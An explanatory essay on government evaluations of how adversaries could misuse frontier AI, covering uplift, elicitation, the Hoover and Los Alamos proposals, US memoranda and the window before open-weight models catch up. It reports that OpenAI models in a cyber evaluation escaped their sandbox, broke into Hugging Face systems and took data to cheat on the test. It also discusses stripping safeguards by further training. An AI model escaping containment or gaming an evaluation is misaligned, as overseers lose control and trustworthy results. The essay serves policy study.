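# National security evaluations of how adversaries could misuse frontier AI, and the window before powerful AI spreads

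## What a national security evaluation asks and who carries it out

A national security evaluation of AI is a test, run by or for a government, of what hostile states, criminals or terrorists could do with AI against a country or its allies. Most of these tests concern cyberattacks and biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The main argument for running them early is that a new capability appears first in a few models controlled by a few companies, and many people can have it some months or years later. A government that learns of the capability before it spreads still has time to prepare.

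The tests centre on *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train each one to write, program and reason on almost any subject, so the chemistry knowledge that helps a pharmaceutical company could also help a poisoner. Developers cannot tell in advance what a new model will be able to do, so they *evaluate* it by setting it tasks under controlled conditions and scoring the results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, distinguishes an evaluation from a capability assessment. An assessment combines several evaluations with experts' judgement of what the scores mean, which is the most difficult part.

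### Starting from an enemy or from a product

A *product safety evaluation* tests the risks of one particular model as its developer intends to release it, with its filters and terms of use. The tester already has the model, and the results inform a decision about it. A national security evaluator starts with an adversary and its goals, then looks for any AI that would help achieve them.

Philip Zelikow, one of the people behind a 2024 proposal for such work, drew this distinction in an interview for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. He considers checking private products a national security matter once a product could help someone kill thousands of people. He treated what "the worst people in the world could do with frontier AI" as a separate question. Those people may not use a commercial product at all. An adversary might, for instance, train a model on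 satellite telemetry, which is outside the business of commercial developers, and governments would learn nothing about that model by certifying the chatbots on the market.

The starting point also affects which attackers a tester considers. The Frontier Model Forum compared the thresholds at which its members tighten their precautions against cyber misuse, and found two that were common: a model that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that carries out whole attacks without human help. The companies' rules generally have little on skilled and well-funded hacking groups, although the forum accepts that these may be capable of the greatest harm. Microsoft is a partial exception, since its highest risk level includes help to "a well-resourced and expert actor". This emphasis makes some sense for a company deciding on a release, because a novice probably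 gains more from a public chatbot than a professional does, but a defence ministry that adopted the same emphasis would leave out its main opponents.

In practice, one test can serve both purposes. Developers often test a model before adding safety measures, to find the most it can do, and again afterwards. The later result describes the product, while the earlier one better indicates what the model could do for a foreign intelligence service that stole a copy and removed its protections.

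Misuse differs from *misalignment*, which is a model's failure to behave as its developers and users intended. A model that obeys every instruction is still dangerous if its user wants to do harm. Carter Musheno separates misuse from misalignment in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

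### The working vocabulary

A *threat model* sets out, step by step, how an actor with given skills and resources could cause a particular harm. For example, a moderately skilled criminal gang might use AI to find an unknown flaw in hospital software, break in, lock the patient records and demand a ransom. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to write down the assumptions in a threat model and look for the bottlenecks, the steps that defeat most attackers today. An evaluator can then test the AI on those steps, which is far more informative than testing "hacking" in general.

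*Uplift* is how much better an actor does with the model than with the other tools already available. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 34 per cent for the group with the model, not 47 per cent.

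Results also depend on how thorough the evaluator is at *elicitation*, which means using tools, prompting or further training to draw out the most a model can do. A model that fails a security puzzle in a chat window may solve it once the evaluator gives it a command line and standard hacking software. A capable adversary would do the same, so a government that does too little elicitation will underestimate the threat. Developers have no common standard for elicitation, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, so their scores are hard to compare.

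*Safeguards* are measures that stop a model from helping with harm, such as refusals, filters and account monitoring. A model with safeguards might explain how ransomware works but refuse to write any. Training a model to refuse changes its behaviour without removing the capability, and someone who can train the model further can undo the refusals.

Anyone can do that to an *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters are free to download, run and alter. Nobody can recall such a model after its release. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute has compared the cyber skills of leading open models, including GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, with those of closed models.

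### Distance to harm

A model can score very well on a test of dangerous knowledge without making anyone much more dangerous. Musheno's CSIS guide explains why using a metaphor of ladders and gates. The gate is the point at which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor, and its height represents how difficult the harm is to achieve, not how severe it would be. The ladder is everything the actor can use to reach that point, including expertise, money, materials, staff and access to the target. Every actor starts with some rungs. AI adds some of the missing ones, and the gap that remains is the actor's distance to harm.

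A model that is good at finding unknown flaws in software gives a novice a great deal of skill, but the novice may still have no servers to attack from, no way to launder a ransom and no idea what to do when the first attempt fails. A criminal group may have the servers, the laundering channels and the experience, and lack only the rare specialist who finds the flaws. If the model does the specialist's work, the group may be able to carry out the attack. A state already employs such specialists, so it gains speed and the ability to attack many more targets at once.

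Suppose, for illustration, that a harm takes two independent steps, and that a model raises anyone's chance of completing the first from 10 per cent to 50 per cent. A novice with a 1 per cent chance of completing the second step goes from a 0.1 per cent chance of overall success to 0.5 per cent. An organisation with a 90 per cent chance of completing the second goes from 9 per cent to 45 per cent. Both chances rise fivefold, and a test of the first step would give the same score in both cases, but only the organisation now has a nearly even chance of succeeding.

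The novice's half a per cent chance of success also matters if there are enough novices. A thousand of them would produce five successes on average, up from one. The Frontier Model Forum lists as an open question how to weigh small gains across a whole population of attackers against a large gain for one. Such small gains are also a reason to watch *proliferation*, the spread of a capability to many actors, as well as the capability itself.

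Biology provides an example of this gap. The study with the 4.7 figure measured written protocols. In a laboratory trial of models from mid-2025 with 153 participants, researchers found no significant effect of AI on whether people completed a multi-stage task. The two results are compatible because writing a procedure and carrying it out are different tasks. They do not show that the gap is permanent, and the models in the trial are now old.

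The share of the necessary steps that AI can handle varies by field. Computer intrusion happens almost entirely online, and according to CSIS, a model can now carry out most of the steps by itself. A model can explain uranium enrichment, but it cannot supply centrifuges or uranium. The actor also matters, because a state with a civil nuclear industry already meets many of the physical requirements and could benefit from a model's help with the technical decisions.

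Musheno's analogy comes from his own analysis and has no unit for measuring a rung. It is useful because it requires an evaluator to record the harm, the actor, what that actor already has, the bottleneck that the model weakens, and the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise. The record should also cover the human work and physical constraints that remain, and whether the same capability helps defenders. A virology exam score alone provides almost none of this information.

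### How evaluators get their evidence

*Question sets* are the cheapest method. A model answers questions on subjects such as virology or network security, usually with automatic marking, and a government learns which models score high enough to deserve a closer look. The Frontier Model Forum warns that questions leaked into the training data inflate the scores, and that once models score near the maximum, the set can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one.

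*Comparisons of people with and without a model*, also called uplift studies or controlled trials, typically assign participants at random to work with AI or with ordinary tools such as a search engine. A government can learn from them whether people of a given skill get further with AI than without it. The protocol study and the laboratory trial above were both comparisons of this kind.

For cyberattack, evaluators build *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks on which a model can try attacks without doing harm. Governments can use a range to test whether a model can link many separate steps into a complete intrusion, which single puzzles cannot show. Ranges often have no defenders, so a model's success there may overstate how well it would do on a guarded network. Evaluators also have to keep the model isolated from real networks. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in one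 of its internal cyber evaluations had escaped their isolated environment and reached the internet. By the company's preliminary account, which CSIS summarises, they broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, and took information that helped them cheat on the evaluation.

In an *expert red team*, specialists probe a model freely and follow up on whatever looks worrying. Governments can add people with *secret knowledge*. Someone with a clearance who knows how a weapon works can judge whether the model's answer is correct, which outsiders cannot do.

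In *covert tests*, the testers hide from a model's developer or operator that they work for a government. The government can use these tests to learn how the model responds to an ordinary customer, or an enemy posing as one, who has no special access.

Finally, investigators can *study real attacks*, using logs and other traces to establish what the attackers did with AI. A government can learn from this what its adversaries can already do, but only after an attack. This work is getting faster. Hugging Face reported that it used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events from the July intrusion in hours instead of days.

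None of these methods is likely to be conclusive on its own. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that companies base their decisions on evidence from several evaluations, but admits that the field does not yet know which combination is enough.

### The British and American institutes

Two government bodies do much of the public work. The United Kingdom set up its AI Safety Institute, the world's first with state backing, in November 2023, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and on 14 February 2025 the responsible minister, Peter Kyle, announced its current name, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons,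 cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. UK AISI describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it reports having more than 100 technical staff and priority access to the leading models.

The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, in 2023 according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* (2025), an unofficial wiki. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 (CDO Magazine, *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). In autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation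 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists tasks for the center that cover both starting points Zelikow described. Through voluntary agreements with developers, the center leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, giving priority to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses adversaries' systems, including for possible hidden backdoors, and has completed an assessment of GLM-5.2. It coordinates this work with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies.

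## The 2024 proposal to study what hostile actors could do with frontier AI

Zelikow's distinction between checking products and studying enemies comes from *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024). The paper urged the United States and its allies to start finding out in 2025 what hostile actors could do with the most advanced AI. Zelikow is a historian and former diplomat. His co-authors were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation.

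The 2024 proposal did not forecast when AI would match human abilities across the board. It noted that inventors have often failed to foresee how people would use their inventions, and that some important uses came from unplanned pairings, such as lasers with glass fibres in telecommunications. It argued that a government that cannot predict the dangers of AI needs its own means of discovering them, and should begin by experimenting with the models already available.

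### Misused products and purpose-built models

The 2024 essay proposed that governments evaluate two kinds of threat: hostile people and states using the most advanced models possible, and a highly capable, misaligned model that escapes human control. Most of the essay concerns the first, and it divides those evaluations by where the AI comes from.

The 2024 proposal called the misuse of commercial products the "status quo". It proposed that companies do much of the testing and that government evaluators check its quality, because companies "should not grade their own homework". The evaluators would report the risks, and elected governments would weigh them against the benefits, as societies have done with cars, chemicals and electric power.

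"The new" is AI that an enemy designs for its own purposes or trains on its own data, such as military records, stolen files or sensor readings.

Zelikow and colleagues gave three reasons why companies will not study such models well by themselves. The work is unlikely to make a profit. It has nothing to do with the companies' customers or business plans, so they have little incentive to do it. They also lack classified intelligence about what enemies want and what data those enemies hold. A government could solve the first two problems by paying for the work. The third is harder to fix, because a government can share secrets with only a few cleared employees.

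The authors saw no prospect of public institutions matching the companies' capital, staff and experience, so they proposed a partnership in which companies would supply much of the technology and government would supply secret information and the questions to study. They thought the Defense Production Act, a US law on industry's role in national defence, already allowed the president to set this up and even to compel companies to join. They advised against relying on compulsion because the companies' best engineers come from many countries, and enough of them would have to believe that the work made more than one country safer.

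### From a dangerous model to a countermeasure

The authors described their method in pieces, which fit together in five steps:

1. Obtain the most advanced models that exist, or that an enemy could build.
2. Push them towards what an enemy would want, with tools, prompting or further training, and add secret government data where an enemy might have something similar.
3. Find out what the models can then do, and how an attack using them would work.
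4. Design countermeasures, probably with the help of advanced AI.
5. Work out what signs such a project gives off, so that intelligence services can look for the same signs abroad.

The second step distinguishes the proposal from ordinary product testing, because evaluators would change the model until it resembled something an enemy might build. The proposal does not list any signs for the fifth step, but plausible ones would be unusual purchases of data or specialised equipment, or the recruitment of experts in an odd combination of subjects.

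They justified the method by comparing it with vaccine research, in which designers work with dangerous pathogens, and sometimes create them, in expensive laboratories with elaborate safeguards. Zelikow went further in his interview with the Hoover Institution, saying that scientists have to develop the virus in order to develop the vaccine. The essay's "sometimes" is more accurate, because a vaccine designer can often start from a pathogen that already infects people. An evaluator who trains a model towards an enemy's goals, however, may create a capability that nobody yet has. Countermeasures may also be slow to develop. A programmer can often patch a software flaw soon after learning of it, but a country that learns of a new way to find its submarines may need decades to replace them.

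### Security, allies and open models

Zelikow and colleagues wanted governments to regulate the safety and security of this work as they regulate research on the most dangerous biological agents. They expected the work to need Level 5, the strictest of RAND's security levels for AI systems. RAND researchers had judged that level infeasible "without significant government assistance".

They also wanted a small coalition to share the work, building on the American and British institutes' existing partnership in testing models. They would not automatically have added Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. That alliance grew out of cooperation in intercepting communications, mainly during the Second World War, and they wanted governments to decide the membership of an AI coalition on its own merits. Around the coalition they imagined a larger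 suppliers' group, open to China, to work on common safety problems. Such a group might be feasible because a few countries dominate the supply of AI hardware outside China: the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel. They thought a treaty like those on nuclear weapons would be premature, since companies still controlled the technology and the United States and Soviet Union had needed eighteen years to reach even their first nuclear agreement.

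The 2024 proposal included a presumption against releasing the most advanced open-weight models until independent evaluators had tested them. Like an adversary, the evaluators should remove a model's safeguards and train it further on data that adversaries might use, so a model that originally refused every dangerous request could still fail.

This is a sensible test, but by the authors' own argument it has a weakness. They warned that new techniques can make a model much more capable than it seemed on release day, and by then nobody can recall it. They accepted that restrictions would slow but not stop the spread of dangerous capabilities, and thought evaluation would matter even more if restrictions failed.

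### The objection to building dangerous models

Training a model to do terrible harm creates a real danger, even if the purpose is evaluation. A thief who copies the file gets the finished capability, and its owners may never notice. Containment can also fail without a theft, as it did when OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment in July 2026.

Zelikow and colleagues called such models a "fraught, humbling, and morally challenging necessity", arguing that building them may be the best way to prevent or counter the harm. In the interview, Zelikow compared the situation with the discovery of nuclear fission. He argued that because governments did not ban fission research, they had a duty to stay at its frontier and learn what weapons it made possible before an enemy did.

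This reply is persuasive if an enemy could soon build the same thing anyway and the evaluators can keep their own version secure. If an enemy couldn't build it soon, the evaluators may create a danger years early. Their ability to keep it secure was doubtful when the essay appeared. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, reported that experts believed a determined state could steal the leading companies' models. Biological research, from which Zelikow and colleagues took their idea of regulation, is also an awkward precedent. Their essay describes attempts to improve the oversight of highly risky research as disappointing, even in the United States.

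A more cautious version of the proposal would avoid some of the danger. Evaluators can learn a good deal by giving an existing model better tools and instructions, which produces no new model for anyone to steal. They could train a model further only for threats where the results would change a defensive decision, train it for one step of an attack instead of the whole attack, and delete it afterwards. This approach would give them a less complete picture of what an enemy could do.

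Secrecy also makes it hard for a rival government to tell a laboratory that builds dangerous AI to study it from one that intends to use it. President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), issued two months before the essay appeared, ordered officials to plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats and to consider how to prevent others from mistaking the tests for "offensive capability development". The published text includes no suggestions for doing so.

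The fear of being misunderstood is reasonable. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with senior national security figures, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) warned that a state may find preventive war attractive if it fears that an opponent is about to gain a decisive advantage. Zelikow and colleagues only partly addressed this risk. They proposed talking to China about general safety while excluding it from the inner coalition, which would protect the secrets but do little to reassure China about the secret work. Governments could publish the purpose and rules of such a programme, and allies could inspect it, but a suspicious rival would still have to take their word for most of it.

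### What a failed test proves

The proposal also depends on how good the evaluators are. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit research group, argued that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. A model that fails to break into a test computer may have failed because the evaluators used the wrong tools, gave it too little time or thought of the wrong attack.

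The proposal's best example is GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model. In one security benchmark, it exploited only 5 per cent of the buffer overflows, a common type of flaw. Researchers on a project called Naptime then gave it better software for the task without changing the model itself. It exploited 71 per cent in a single attempt, and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

A failed test still provides some information, but how much depends on the team's skill. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an enemy could obtain a certain capability from today's models, and its own team tries to produce the capability and fails. If the team would succeed 60 per cent of the time when success was possible, the government should lower its estimate to about 15 per cent (0.12 divided by 0.82). If the team would succeed 95 per cent of the time, the estimate should fall to about 2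 per cent. Nobody knows which figure to use, because, as Barnett and Thiergart pointed out, evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything a model can do.

No test can prove that a model cannot help with an attack. This is a bigger problem for a company making a safety case for releasing a model than for the Hoover proposal, in which a government tries to find out what an enemy could do and one successful test is enough for a warning. But strategic surprise comes from the attacks that the government failed to reproduce or never considered, and it learns little about those even from a long list of successful tests.

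Barnett and Thiergart thought evaluators could in principle rule out a particular misuse if they were better than the attackers at finding it. They considered this realistic against amateurs and much less so against states. Evaluators have some advantages, such as early access and versions of a model without safeguards, but lose most of them if the model leaks or its developer releases the weights. If an enemy trains a model on its own data, evaluators may have no equivalent data. Barnett and Thiergart gave the example of a language model that is also trained on genetic data and identifies a biological danger that people have overlooked.

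Evaluators also hope to see weaker, earlier forms of a dangerous capability, which would give them time to prepare. Barnett and Thiergart saw no good reason to expect this every time. The time between the weaker form and the dangerous one might be shorter than the time between tests, or both forms might appear at once.

Newer models have made the upper bound even harder to find. Many can now use more computing power to reason about a problem before they answer, and Pruet and colleagues noted that a task impossible with little reasoning may become possible with much more. A test result therefore depends on the evaluators' computing power as well as their skill, and a wealthy state may have more computing power than they do. Evaluators who don't find a capability can honestly report only that their team, with stated tools, time and computing power, did not find it. Officials would still need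 general defences in case someone else did.

### Starting from the technical environment

*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) starts instead with how AI changes the technical environment in which people create threats, and leaves particular attacks until later. The paper comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which works on American nuclear weapons. Jason Pruet was also the first author of the OpenAI paper.

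They did this because it is often easier to give a useful warning about a class of threats than to work out how to create one of them. They also worried that officials with a list of separate threats might deal with each one and think the country safe, even though the conditions behind all of them had changed.

The proposal's main concern was the speed of science. At successive competitions between 1994 and 2016, researchers predicting the shapes of the most complex proteins raised their accuracy from about 14 to 32 per cent. Within a few years, an AI system called AlphaFold reached an accuracy that, the proposal estimates, would have taken until the 2070s at the earlier rate. Developers of an AI system for weather simulation reported a 45,000-fold increase in speed, which faster computers alone would not have provided until about 2045. Military planners buy submarines and missiles that must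 last for decades, on the assumption that science will advance at roughly its old pace. Even without inventing a weapon, one can conclude that equipment whose safety depends on slow science may become vulnerable long before its planned retirement.

These examples are among AI's greatest scientific successes, so they are a poor guide to the average field. Pruet and colleagues acknowledged in 2026 that researchers had very few measurements of AI's overall effect on science and that experts still disagreed widely about it. The warning is reasonable for planners who have room for a margin of safety, but they cannot use it to determine how large the margin should be.

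Generous and colleagues also considered the cost of searching for a discovery. They imagined six mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, who together produce one promising idea a year for breaking a code, at a cost of about $1.4 million in salaries. They estimated that AI could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. At 30 cents an idea, the AI is better value even if each of its ideas is only about one five-millionth as likely to succeed as the mathematicians' idea. The figures are illustrative, and the comparison applies only to problems where checking an answer costs little and the AI's ideas have some chance of working.

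This argument led the Los Alamos authors back to experiments. They wrote that no theory can predict what 100,000 AI agents on a supercomputer might discover, and that "without trying ourselves it is not possible to know". They proposed a large computing centre, called an AI Factory for Defense Science, to support national security evaluations in the "critical window" between the creation of powerful AI and its wide spread. They thought this window was short but perhaps long enough to give decision-makers a usable warning.

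The centre would also develop new capabilities for the American military. That may be efficient, but it strengthens the objection to the Hoover proposal, because a rival who suspected the centre of doing more than defensive research would be right. There is also no evidence for the proposal's guess that adversaries are, or soon will be, producing and evaluating tens of thousands of military "breakthroughs" a week, so a government should not base its budget on that figure.

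The OpenAI paper raises a difficulty for the fifth step of the Hoover method, searching for signs of similar work abroad. Pruet and colleagues thought it might be essentially impossible to tell from outside what an adversary had discovered in a small data centre. Intelligence services might more easily detect activity before and after the discovery, such as collecting unusual data or physically testing a design.

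### Both methods applied to penalty kicks

To illustrate the difference, suppose a national football association is worried about penalty shoot-outs. A rival might train an AI on video of the association's players and use it to tell its own goalkeeper which way each player is likely to shoot.

Using the Hoover method, the association would obtain the best available model for analysing video and train it on every recording of its own players that a rival might have, including film of practice sessions. Suppose goalkeepers normally dive the correct way on 40 penalties out of 100, but on 60 with the model's advice. The analysts discover that most of the improvement comes from the angle of the player's standing foot. As a countermeasure, the players can practise varying that angle. The analysts also find that the model needed hundreds of close-up recordings, so the association watches for strangers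 filming at practice and for rivals buying old footage.

Using the Los Alamos method, the association would start with what AI has changed about football. Studying thousands of hours of video once took a staff of analysts months, and now almost any team can do it with AI. This exposes every habit that was safe because nobody had time to study it, in penalties but also in corner kicks, throw-ins and the timing of substitutions. The association can tell its coaches to change their routines more often, even if it does not know how a rival would predict a corner.

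The penalty study gives the players something exact to practise, but it would not reveal a threat to their corners. The general warning covers corners, but it doesn't show a coach which habit to change first or how much difference that would make. Even if the penalty model had failed, a rival with better film might still succeed, so the association could not conclude that its players were unpredictable.

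Governments could first use general analysis to choose a few threats worth studying, then build models only for those where the details would change how they respond. They would build fewer dangerous models and have some protection against threats that their evaluators failed to reproduce.

### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

Zelikow and colleagues were building on an existing policy. Biden's memorandum of 24 October 2024, known as NSM-25, divided the testing of frontier AI among several agencies. Its main orders on testing were these:

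| Agency | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute, Commerce Department | Seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release | 180 days |
| National Security Agency | Develop rapid classified tests of how far AI could help cyberattackers | 120 days |
| Department of Energy | Seek to develop rapid tests for nuclear and radiological risks | 120 days |
| Energy and Homeland Security departments, with the AI Safety Institute | Plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats | 210 days |

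Biden also told agencies to share their results with the institute within 30 days. Zelikow and colleagues believed that the memorandum "plainly envisioned" the study of hostile tools as well as commercial products. The published orders only partly support this reading. They concern existing and near-future models, and their closest match to the Hoover method is an instruction to test some models for nuclear risks after further training that might improve their performance. A classified annex dealt with adversaries' use of AI and may have gone further.

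All four deadlines fell after Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025. That month Shaw (2025) noted in *The National Security Memo on AI* that Trump could rescind the memorandum on his first day. He did not, and later in 2025 an interviewer on the Just Security podcast episode *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape* observed that the memorandum was still in place, although Trump had already revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

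Trump finally rescinded it on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), described the aim as giving soldiers and intelligence officers the most advanced and reliable AI. Most of the new testing orders therefore concern AI that the government itself will use. Trump addressed them to the defence, intelligence and energy agencies, among others, but not to the Commerce Department.

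Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, assessed the change for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the National Security Agency, wrote that the administration was moving testing from a civilian standards body into the security agencies. However, the Commerce Department's centre still runs voluntary, unclassified tests of frontier models. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, saw "more continuity than change" in policy for the security agencies. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, read the memorandum alongside an executive order on AI security from three days earlier, and saw the administration as more cautious than when it took office in 2025.

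The new memorandum keeps parts of the Hoover agenda. Trump told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI that threatens the United States. He also ordered security agencies to partner with willing companies, which may include joint attempts to break AI systems, and asked for a plan that includes a test range for national security uses of AI. The National Security Agency and the intelligence director had until 3 October 2026 to submit standard testing methods for review. The public text contains no order to build models as an enemy would, and no replacement for Biden's orders on classified chemical, biological and nuclear tests. Trump did call for a new classified annex, due by 3 September, which could contain either.

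## The window between first demonstration and wide availability

The Hoover and Los Alamos proposals both assume that a government can learn about a dangerous capability before its enemies can use it. This requires a *window*, a period between the first demonstration of a capability in a frontier model and its wide availability. A correct warning may be useless if the window is too short.

### Five premises

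The argument for testing models during the window has five premises:

1. A new capability appears first in a few hands, and none of them are hostile.
2. Government evaluators get access to the model at that stage.
3. The evaluators find the uses that attackers would later find.
4. Defenders can act on the warning before the capability spreads.
5. After it has spread, the first news of a threat may be an attack.

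An adversary could be the first to develop a dangerous capability. For general-purpose models this looked unlikely in autumn 2026, when Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top place on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores on many standard tests. But a public ranking cannot include a model that a foreign military has trained in secret on its own data. If that model is the first with some capability, there is a window in which only the adversary can use it to attack and nobody else has had a reason to prepare. The government would then have to learn of the capability from spies or reproduce it independently, and rely on general defences in the meantime.

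Evaluators' access to models depends partly on the companies' goodwill. The US Commerce Department's testing agreements, for instance, are voluntary. If evaluators first see a model on the day it goes on sale, they have no head start on customers, some of whom may be hostile. The company may also have used the model internally for months, in which case part of the window will have passed before testing begins.

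Even with early access, evaluators may miss an important way to misuse a model. Barnett and Thiergart argued that failing to find a dangerous use is weak evidence that none exists. Attackers will also eventually outnumber the evaluators and have more time. The Centre for Future Generations warned in *Beyond the binary* that without advance testing, people may discover that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after it has been released and misused.

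Someone also has to be able to act on the warning. If officials keep a finding secret, the hospitals and power companies at risk will not change anything. If no defence exists, or the only one takes ten years to build, the government's main remaining option is to delay the capability's spread.

An attack is only sometimes the first news of what a released model can do. Attackers need time to learn its capabilities, and evaluators can test it during that time, though they may not have long. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and by 25 June a security consultant had told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get round its safeguards (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). Such discussion is still some way short of an attack. If testing after release regularly gave enough warning, early access would still save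 time, but it would no longer be essential.

### Toner's adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called this period an *adaptation buffer*. She began by noting that the cost of training the world's best model keeps rising, because each new generation uses more computing power, while the cost of matching a level of performance that someone has already reached falls quickly.

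Better training methods and better chips contribute to the fall in cost. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later another company, Mosaic, claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. Twenty-nine organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 by 2024. People also need less equipment to run a model of a given quality. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

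Toner therefore distinguished two kinds of policy target. A *frontier target* is whatever the best models are at any given time. A government that wants to limit how many actors can build the largest systems can concentrate on the few that own enormous computing clusters. A *fixed-capability target* is a particular level of skill, such as enough to help a novice attack an electricity grid. More actors can reach that level every year, so a government that wants to prevent this has to watch a growing number of them. Misuse by terrorists is a fixed-capability problem, because a terrorist can use last year's model if it is good enough.

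She compared this with an imaginary world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less uranium, and less enrichment, every year. At first, inspectors could watch large stocks of uranium and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Some people reply that the frontier is what matters, because defenders with the newest model can beat attackers with an older one. Toner thought this would work to some extent in some cases, and treated it as one part of adaptation. Much of the adaptation she had in mind does not involve AI. It includes training the staff of infrastructure companies, stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring disease.

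She describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. The first is to delay wide availability through limited measures. Companies already do this when they keep their newest models private, and Anthropic went further with Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The second is to start the buffer earlier by forecasting more clearly which dangerous capabilities are coming.

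In Helen Toner's essay, the buffer starts when people know what bad actors will soon be able to do, so it can open before the capability exists. Shorter accounts tend to omit this. For example, the description of her episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast starts the buffer at the first demonstration. Toner thought the buffer had already opened for models that could help novices make known pathogens, partly because OpenAI had described its own models as "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help.

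### Warning time

*Warning time* is the part of the window that remains once evaluators have recognised the threat:

warning time = date of wide availability − date of recognition

It is sufficient if it is at least as long as the time defenders need.

Suppose open-weight models match a new capability seven months after its first demonstration, and evaluators take one month to recognise the threat. Defenders then have six months. If they need three months to patch the affected software, they finish with three months to spare, but a two-year programme to develop and stockpile medical countermeasures would finish 18 months too late.

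Even an instant evaluation would reduce that shortfall by only a month. To finish the biodefence programme in time, the government would have to start it 17 months before the first demonstration, based on a forecast. Otherwise it would have to delay wide availability by 18 months, or combine a shorter delay with an earlier start.

Some forecasts will be wrong, so a government that acts on them will spend some money on programmes it doesn't need. If half of such forecasts came true, a government that always acted on them would pay for two programmes, on average, for each one it needed. That price is reasonable for better disease monitoring, which also helps with natural outbreaks, but harder to justify for a vaccine against one particular engineered virus.

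Nobody knows the date of wide availability in advance either, and an average can mislead. Suppose the lag is equally likely to be four months or ten. The average lag is still seven months and the average warning time still six, but a patching effort that takes five months will be late half the time. A cautious government should plan for a lag near the short end of the range.

The time defenders need is also easy to underestimate. A patch protects only those who install it, and publishing it gives attackers a clue to the flaw it repairs. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview built eight working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) from 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) then reported similar results from the open-weight model GLM-5.3. The model turned fixes that were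 public but had not yet reached users into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Defenders may therefore have months to find and repair their flaws, but much less time to install each repair once it is public.

Several warnings at once can also overload the people who have to respond. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a month nicknamed "Black October" for its rush of critical vulnerability disclosures, and cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the specialists who respond to cyberattacks were under strain. A patching effort that normally takes three months will take longer if the same engineers are busy with ten others.

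### How far behind open-weight models are

The best public evidence on how long the window lasts comes from comparing open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. Capabilities can also spread in other ways, but open releases have known dates.

Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that the best open models trailed the best models of any kind by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open model available and counted back to the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better.

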